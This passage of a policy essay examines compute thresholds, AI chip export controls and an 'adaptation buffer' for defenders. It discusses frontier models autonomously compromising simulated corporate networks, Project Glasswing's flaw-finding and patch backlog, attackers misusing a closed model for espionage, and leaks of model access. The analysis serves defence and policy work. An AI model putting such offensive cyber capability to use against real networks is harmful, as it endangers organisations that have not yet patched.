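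The range narrows from both ends. U rises as hardware improves, and M drifts down because, as Goodman and colleagues observed, better algorithms let smaller computers do the same job. This is the delay calculation from earlier, with the freely available computer in place of the rival's. If U grows by a factor s each year and M falls by a factor g, the control on an application lasts

T = ln(M / U) / ln(s × g)

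years. In the 1990s the growth of ordinary hardware did most of the damage. For AI, better methods probably do more.

Goodman and colleagues found that the computing power needed for most of the applications they studied was already impossible to control. They thought nuclear weapons design and code-breaking, the traditional reasons for the policy, no longer justified it. They had only about three months, and largely left it to intelligence agencies to judge which countries could use the machines. GAO called their study a key element in the decision to loosen the controls, but found two significant limitations in it.

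Their advice on revising the number is probably more valuable than the number. They wanted a review at least every 12 months, using an open method that others could repeat, because officials had tended to put off reviews until industry complained loudly enough. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which didn't represent the main panel's views, had already called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and suggested indexing them.

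### Chip-speed limits under the same test

The main US limit on AI chips is a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also needs a licence if its performance density is at least 5.92. The January 2026 rule kept these limits but made it easier to get a licence for chips with a TPP below 21,000. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), this raised the ceiling for China from Nvidia's H20 to the H200, a chip about six times as powerful.

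Whether such a limit is still useful depends on how many chips the dangerous application needs. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials explained that they had based their earlier controls on the judgement that military and intelligence services could use even small quantities of advanced chips. Perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so a military laboratory that needs a few dozen can almost certainly get them, which means U has already passed M for that purpose.

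Large training runs are different, because a developer has to gather tens of thousands of chips in one place. Suppose the best-supplied Chinese developer can use 100,000 H100-equivalents, which deliver about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on the earlier assumptions. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP is then already out of the control's reach, but one that needs 10^27 isn't. If the developer's hardware grows 1.5-fold a year and g is 3, the control on that capability lasts

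ln(10^27 / (3 × 10^26)) / ln(1.5 × 3) ≈ 0.8 years

or about 10 months. At g = 16 it lasts between four and five months. Chip limits still withhold something by this test, but each thing only briefly.

The loosening of January 2026 also differed from that of January 2002 under this test. In 2002 the administration argued that buyers could get equivalent computers elsewhere. In 2026 Chinese buyers could get some good chips from Huawei, but its estimated output for the year was less than half of what the H200 allowance would have supplied, so the case for loosening had to rest on other reasons, such as American customers' move to faster chips.

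Another old weakness of limits on single machines is that buyers can link many machines together. In the 1990s, linked workstations that were each uncontrolled could do a supercomputer's job, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later counted such clusters as high-performance computers. Goodman and colleagues had warned that Mtops ignored how quickly linked computers could exchange data, and by 2006 the government had replaced it with a different measure. TPP also measures one chip at a time, so Chinese companies could order three million graphics cards that were each slow enough to comply.

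The November 2026 rule on remote access avoids part of this problem by adding up the TPP in linked data centres. But as chips get faster, fewer of them are needed to reach its fixed limit. A data centre crosses the limit of 12 million TPP with 758 H100s but only 223 of the newer B300s, according to National Law Review, and four full racks of B300s are enough. If chips become another four times as fast, one rack will be enough. Small customers will then need a licence just because they replaced old equipment, while better methods let the same 12 million TPP train a stronger model. The limit can therefore produce too many applications for officials to process and still be too high to withhold a dangerous capability.

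### Thresholds on training compute

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. State laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. None of these laws keeps compute from anyone, so U doesn't matter to them in the same way. For them, a useful version of the test is whether some danger begins above the threshold and is mostly absent below it.

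The 10^25 threshold does badly on this test. GPT-4, from March 2023, is above it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out three years later and CAISI put it level with GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that it is just below the threshold. On compute alone, the category therefore includes the much weaker GPT-4 but not V4-Pro. The estimates could be wrong by enough to move V4-Pro over the line, but the threshold would still be an unreliable measure of what a model can do, because the compute a model needs depends on how efficiently its developer trains it.

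A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They assumed that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, that developers spend 30% to 40% of it on training models they release, and that they divide this between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). In April 2025, about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP and 2 were above 10^26.

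They also tried a threshold defined relative to the frontier. For example, a regulator could identify the largest training run to date every three months and apply its rules to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. The table compares the forecasts. Kumar and Manning give running totals for the fixed thresholds and yearly counts for the relative one, so the fixed-threshold columns show the yearly increase in the median total.

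| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

An agency could plan its staffing around 15 models a year, though the 90% interval for the relative threshold runs from about 6 to 35. But the steadiness comes almost entirely from the assumptions. Let S be all the compute that developers spend on training in a year, and m the share that goes to the largest run. In 2023 models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of S. If the average one is x times the size of the largest, their number is

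0.9 × S / (x × m × S) = 0.9 / (x × m)

and S cancels out. With m = 0.16, the middle of the range Kumar and Manning used (on a logarithmic scale), and x = 0.4, a value assumed here, the answer is 14. So the count stays level as long as the industry keeps its shape, however fast it grows. If a few companies pulled far ahead of the rest, m would rise and the count would fall.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every real count fell within the 90% interval. This is limited support, since they had fitted the model to data from the same years. In 2021 and 2022, the real number of models near the frontier was about twice the median estimate. The forecasts for fixed thresholds are probably too low because the database covers only notable models, but some of the models will never come under American or European law.

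### How a relative number fails

A steady workload is a good reason to use a relative threshold only if the danger also moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier. As an invented example of risk from the absolute amount, suppose the largest run today uses 10^27 FLOP, the size of the largest run grows fivefold a year, a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP, and g is 3. Both thresholds then start at the dangerous level.

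| Years from now | FLOP the dangerous capability needs | Fixed threshold | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

After three years, a developer could use 27 times the compute that the dangerous capability needs without reaching the fixed threshold, and about 3,400 times without reaching the relative one. The relative threshold's records would not reveal this failure, because the regulator would still be reviewing about 15 models a year, all near the frontier, while far more developers trained dangerous models below the threshold. Someone would have to test models the rule doesn't cover to discover the problem.

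One unusual training run can also move a relative threshold. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5. Kumar and Manning also considered a stricter cut-off, at about a third of the largest run. With Grok 4 as the largest run, that cut-off would have exempted GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model. A regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which companies often keep secret.

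A government pursuing the frontier-relative goal wants a number that moves with the frontier, as long as officials tie it to the right measure. The January 2026 cap does this badly because it is tied to American purchases of one ageing product.

### The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule tried to combine a fixed number with a moving one. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, and officials would by default refuse applications to export outside a group of close allies. BIS never enforced this control, but the rule is one of the most detailed attempts to write a threshold for AI models.

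BIS justified the number in nearly the way that Goodman and colleagues recommended, though without citing them. It reasoned that a control below 10^26 operations would be ineffective because companies already stored the weights of such models around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, at about 10^26 operations, would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. The first argument corresponds to U and the second to M.

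The rule's count of training operations included fine-tuning and some of the compute behind training data produced by other models. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to produce that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. A small model trained mostly on the answers of a closed 10^26 model would therefore have counted as a 10^26 model too. But distillation can work with very little data. The Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples would have been far below a tenth of their model's training, so they would have added nothing to the count.

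Published weights were exempt, because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. A developer could also train a published model further without losing the exemption, up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10^25.) That benchmark figure is what tied the control to open models. Let N be the number of operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a combination of widely used tests. The rule did not control any closed model trained with fewer than N operations. The working threshold was therefore

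max(10^26, N)

*The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this as letting the scale "float upwards". When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption had little or no effect at first. The exemption makes sense because a spy has no reason to steal a model when anyone can download a better one, so a control on the worse model protects nothing. The threshold would have risen only after someone had published the capability and the attempt to withhold it had failed.

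BIS also specified that N "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", to give exporters certainty. Suppose an open model sets N at 5 × 10^26, and methods then become three times as efficient. Matching that open model now takes only 1.7 × 10^26 operations, but N stays the same. A company could train a closed model with 4 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to 1.2 × 10^27 with the old methods, and export its weights freely, even though the model has 2.4 times the effective compute of the open model that set the exemption.

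According to the preamble, the exemption is for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the rule compares numbers of operations. If DeepSeek's published methods are enough to reproduce its V4-Pro model, N for a model of that level is no more than about 10^25, and the threshold stays at 10^26. An American company that used 2 × 10^26 operations inefficiently and ended up with a weaker model would still have needed a licence, though anyone could download V4-Pro. BIS seems to have expected open developers to catch up by using more compute, but much of their progress has come from methods that need less.

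Companies would also have had trouble applying the rule. They could classify their own models, rely on technical opinions from the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS. But the comparison relied on popular tests, and open models tend to score better on those than on private tests. That could have set N too high and exempted closed models that were stronger than any published model.

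### Revising a number on a schedule

To keep a capability out of reach, a threshold has to fall as fast as the compute requirement. A rule could schedule yearly reductions in advance, but officials would have to choose a value for g, the factor by which the requirement falls each year. Starting at 10^26, the threshold after one year would be 3.3 × 10^25 at g = 3 and 1.7 × 10^24 at g = 60. If officials chose 3 and the true value was 60, the rule would miss most of the dangerous models within a year, while the opposite error would soon bring many harmless models under the rule.

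Testing is a better guide to setting the threshold than a formula. Each year a government could test the strongest models trained below the threshold for the capability it fears. If one has it, the threshold is too high. If many models above the threshold are weaker than models below it, as with GPT-4 and V4-Pro, the threshold no longer identifies the dangerous models and officials need a different measure. There may really be many dangerous models, so a long list of covered models is a failure only when most of them are harmless and the agency can't examine the rest properly.

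The history of supercomputer thresholds suggests that officials would find it much easier to raise a threshold than to lower it. Every change in the table above was an increase. Manufacturers lobby for increases, but few companies would ask the government to bring their own models under a rule. Congress required the president to justify raising a limit, but nobody had to justify leaving one unchanged. A fixed-capability threshold should probably fall each year by default, unless officials show from tests that it can stay where it is. The EU's AI Office could do this, because it can move its threshold in either direction.

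Even a well-run schedule eventually lowers the threshold until it can't be enforced. On the earlier assumptions, sixteen H100s can do 10^22 FLOP in less than three weeks, and few governments could watch every cluster that small. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP and keeps pace with better methods falls to 10^22 after 8.4 years at g = 3 and 3.3 years at g = 16. U has then passed M, and by the test of Goodman and colleagues the government should drop the control.

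## Using a lead to defend against capabilities that have spread

Even a well-run control on a dangerous capability eventually stops working, and the capability is still dangerous when it does. Under one proposal, governments accept that the capability will spread, use controls only to delay it, and prepare in the meantime. Defenders also get access to frontier models, which are stronger than the ones attackers can download. The proposal combines the two goals of compute control because it needs both a delay before the capability spreads and a lead over whoever gets it.

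Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe the general idea as reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling who builds and gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

Nuclear nonproliferation is the best-known attempt to stop a technology from spreading. It has taken international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Governments could enforce it to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner imagines a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a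 few enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. She expects any permanent attempt to keep an AI capability from terrorists to become invasive and ineffective in the same way.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner, who studies AI policy, separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets", which are the two goals under other names. Between the time a frontier model gains a capability and the time anyone can have it, there is a gap that she calls an adaptation buffer. During the gap, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer is

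time to prepare = date the capability spreads − date preparation starts

A government can delay the first date or bring the second one forward. Toner favours limited controls that delay the first, such as companies keeping new frontier models private for a while. Better forecasting brings the second forward. Halving a compute ceiling added two to eight months to the delays calculated earlier, depending on the rate of algorithmic progress. A forecast that identified the capability six months before any model had it would add about as much time without restricting anyone.

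For the buffer to protect people, several things have to go right:

- The leader notices the capability before others have it.
- Defenders get access to the stronger model, or at least to what it finds.
- They install the fixes before the capability spreads.
- The defence scales, so that it covers everyone an attacker might choose and keeps up as models improve.

A compute lead helps most with noticing dangerous capabilities early. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors in compute to encounter these capabilities first, so they want those companies to test for them and share the results with governments.

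Toner doesn't claim the strategy will definitely work. Several threats might arrive within a few years of each other, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doesn't apply the argument to loss of human control. Societies have long experience adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but they have no experience dealing with machines smarter than humans.

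### What the models of 2026 could do

The first large test of this idea came in cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute then found that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

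Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The test used a fictional company's network, which had modern protections and, unlike the earlier test, no planted attack route. A model started without a password and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems.

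AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models analysed network protocols, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

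The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders or responding to them.
- One of the standard Windows defences was off for technical reasons.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip some of the outer defences.

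However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* points out that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He doesn't think the result shows that the models could get past a capable security team.

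The test also shows that forecasting, one of Toner's two ways to lengthen the buffer, is difficult. AISI's specialists built the test and still misjudged when a model would solve it.

### Access for defenders

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it. The organisations used the model to search their own software for flaws, and Anthropic used it to search open-source software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, including some in power, water and healthcare, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of defenders would eventually need such tools.

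OpenAI also gives some customers more access than others. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes Daybreak as OpenAI's most advanced offering for cyber work, open only to trusted partners. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, OpenAI said the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter safeguards against high-risk requests and that customers who want wider access must pass an extra security check.

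Staged access gives some defenders more time to prepare than others. If open models match Mythos Preview six months after its announcement, a partner that joined at the announcement in April has six months to find and fix flaws in its software, and one that joined in June has about four. Everyone else has to wait for updates from the companies and volunteers who maintain their software.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

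Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, and that several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while preparing one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Open-source projects were much slower to fix what the model found. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, gave the first public count of reports and patches, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. The candidate flaws are of every severity, and some turn out not to be real.

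| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, clearing the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws would take nearly four years, even if nobody reported another one. The true backlog may be smaller, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports are duplicates. But many flaws hadn't been reported yet. By November outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of those to maintainers.

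Anthropic also reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That average covers only flaws already patched, in a programme a few months old, so it leaves out those that will take a year.

People are the main constraint, because someone has to check that a flaw is real, write a report and design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many maintainers are volunteers, and Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Models can write patches too, but a maintainer has to trust the stranger who sends one. In Higgins's *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, an Amazon engineer says the tricky part is working with the existing project, because open source has always depended on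 trust.

Critics dispute how useful the findings were. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported the same figure. That is hard to reconcile with the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard, but either number is a small fraction of the total. VulnCheck also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws and rated six others as minor. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it competes with Glasswing for attention, but curl's maintainers made those judgments themselves.

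In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic says it withholds details of the flaws because they would help attackers until users had installed the repairs. It does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which lets people check later that it hasn't altered its claims but doesn't show whether the flaw matters.

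### Whether the interval was long enough

If the 4-to-7-month lag that AISI measured holds, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The October estimate that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity is consistent with this, because it puts that model roughly level with the closed models of March or April. Anthropic forecast a later date, saying in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

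The security testing company Vals found a smaller gap on its simulated networks. According to the-geek.ru, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the hacking tasks and OpenAI's Daybreak completed 81%. An attack with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3 in computing, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol. The tasks required the models to follow a series of steps, so the results may be weak evidence of their ability to invent a new attack.

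The interval seems to have given software companies that control their own code and can send updates straight to users enough time to fix many flaws. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 in three weeks with a publicly available model, mostly because they were repairing their own programs. The interval wasn't long enough for open-source software. Seven months after the announcement, when open models were probably approaching Mythos Preview's level, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws reported to them, and many users hadn't installed those patches.

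This hasn't yet produced a wave of attacks using the flaws Anthropic found. Of the 442 published flaws, VulnCheck identified only two that attackers had exploited. That is somewhat reassuring, but details usually stay private until a patch exists or the deadline for one has passed, so we can infer little about the thousands not yet published. An attacker with a similar model could find some of those independently.

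The next buffer has already begun. Haigh expects open models with Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, based on AISI's lag of 4 to 6 months. The software industry usually publishes a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, which leaves little room if the lag is only 4 months. Someone who takes a few weeks to install each update could then still be exposed when open models catch up. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

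Publishing a patch can also set off an attack. The code of an open-source patch is public, so an attacker can compare it with the old version to find the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, which makes a period of secrecy less useful. The faster attackers can do this, the more it matters how quickly the last users update.

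Besides patching, defenders can interrupt attacks in progress. The Zero Energy models didn't depend on planted flaws, but their attacks took hours, so a security team that noticed in time could have stopped them. The median attack lasted 15.4 hours. If a team checked its alarms only once a day, more than a third of attacks that long would start and finish between checks. Haigh therefore also recommends continuous monitoring, plans for isolating infected systems, tested backups and taking offline any machine that nobody can patch or watch.

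### Defence by quantity of compute

A lead in chips can help defenders even after attackers have an equally good model, because a defender with more compute can search the same program more times. Say a program has F flaws, and each search has a probability p of finding any given one. If the defender makes n searches and fixes a share q of what it finds, the number left is

F × (1 − q × (1 − (1 − p)^n))

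and an attacker who then makes m searches finds a share 1 − (1 − p)^m of those. The table uses invented values, with 100 flaws, a 10% chance of finding each one per search, and an attacker who can afford three searches.

| Defender's searches | Share of found flaws fixed | Flaws left | Flaws the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100 | 27 |
| 3 | All | 73 | 20 |
| 30 | All | 4 | 1 |
| 60 | All | 0.2 | 0.05 |
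| 30 | 12% | 89 | 24 |

If the defender has the same compute as the attacker, it prevents only about a quarter of the damage. If it has ten times as much, it prevents nearly all the damage, and if it has twenty times as much, the attacker will probably find nothing. But if the defender fixes only 12% of what it finds, as with the open-source flaws, having ten times the compute achieves almost nothing.

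Real searches would give a smaller advantage than this, because copies of the same model tend to miss the same things. Defenders therefore have reason to want a better model as well as more chips. On the other hand, one thorough search of a shared piece of software protects everyone who uses it and installs the updates.

Defenders could also attack their own networks before anyone else does. Running a test like Zero Energy every week would cost an organisation about $8,700 a year at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. If an H100 produces 500 tokens a second, as in an earlier hypothetical example, testing 100,000 organisations every week would take about 24,000 H100s. That is less than 0.1% of the American stock estimated for the end of 2026.

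Watching for intruders probably takes more compute, because defenders have to read activity on every system all the time, while an attacker only has to run its model when it chooses. A ninefold advantage like the one Parrack describes would help most here. But having more chips in the United States protects a hospital in Ohio only if someone pays for the monitoring and someone at the hospital acts on the alarms. On the same assumptions, a gang with 16 H100s could still attempt about nine such attacks a day.

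### Why biology is harder

Pilz and colleagues expect some fields, such as biotechnology, to favour the attacker so heavily that better models may not protect anyone. Vaccines take much longer to reach people than software patches do, and the attacker can choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover. A stronger model might design a new vaccine in a day, but trials and manufacturing would still take almost as long.

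Toner discusses using a leader's newest model to design vaccines against viruses that somebody made with an older one. She thinks this could work to some extent in some cases and belongs in a plan for using the buffer, but she doesn't think it removes the danger.

The more promising defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Toner's examples include broad antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine, stockpiles of protective equipment and better monitoring for outbreaks. She also wants companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders, which hinders attackers before there is any disease. She says she isn't an expert in biosecurity and offers these as illustrations.

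Most of these take years to put in place. As a hypothetical example, if a government wanted reusable masks for 20 million essential workers and factories could supply a million a month, it would need 20 months, and no AI model would shorten that by much. At the end of a six-month buffer, 14 million workers would still have no mask. Biological defence therefore has to begin well before a model has the capability, based on a forecast.

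Toner thought the buffer for one biological danger had already begun when she wrote. In its safety report on Deep Research, OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If Toner was right, governments should have been buying masks and paying for screening from then on, whatever they were doing about chips. Where attackers have a large advantage, Pilz and colleagues would also have governments prepare ways to restrict the capability itself.

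### Objections

The leader may use its lead to attack. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urges the United States to achieve "cyber overmatch" and to speed up AI for offence as well as defence. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with an interest in both, but governments need little persuading, since intelligence agencies have long kept some of the flaws they discover for spying. If an agency keeps a flaw secret, nobody patches it, and someone may find it with an open model when the buffer ends. Other countries also have reason to doubt the leader if it says it wants its strongest models for defence, which makes it harder to agree on limits.

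Attackers may misuse closed models instead of waiting for open ones. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that spies had used its Claude model to carry out most of a large espionage campaign. The buffer ends when somebody misuses a closed model, so its length depends on companies' safeguards as well as on how far their rivals lag. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-class model safely.

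Giving defenders access also creates leaks. A group of Discord users got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview early on, according to Propelex, a vendor whose blog is a weak source. Even if each organisation had a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of letting somebody misuse its access, 200 organisations would have an 18% chance of at least one leak each year, and 200,000 would have about 200 leaks. Anthropic's goal of reaching hundreds of thousands of defenders therefore conflicts with keeping the model from attackers. Most leaks would be of accounts, which Anthropic can close, but a leak of the weights would permanently end the buffer.

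The hardest objection to answer is that small organisations patch last. Organisations with money can pay for earlier fixes. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell programme, for example, repairs old versions of open-source software for paying customers. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the programme fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in common Java components, but companies outside it have to wait for a public release, and IBM and Red Hat didn't name the affected components. A public release also helps only if someone at the company is looking for updates. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

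Booz Allen proposes a binding timetable for operators of critical infrastructure to prepare. A deadline would probably get large utilities to act, but a small water company may not have anyone who can do the work. A government could pay for repairs and monitoring at such organisations, or require suppliers to update their products automatically. Both measures take time to arrange, and the software on a hospital scanner may be so old that no one is willing to support it.
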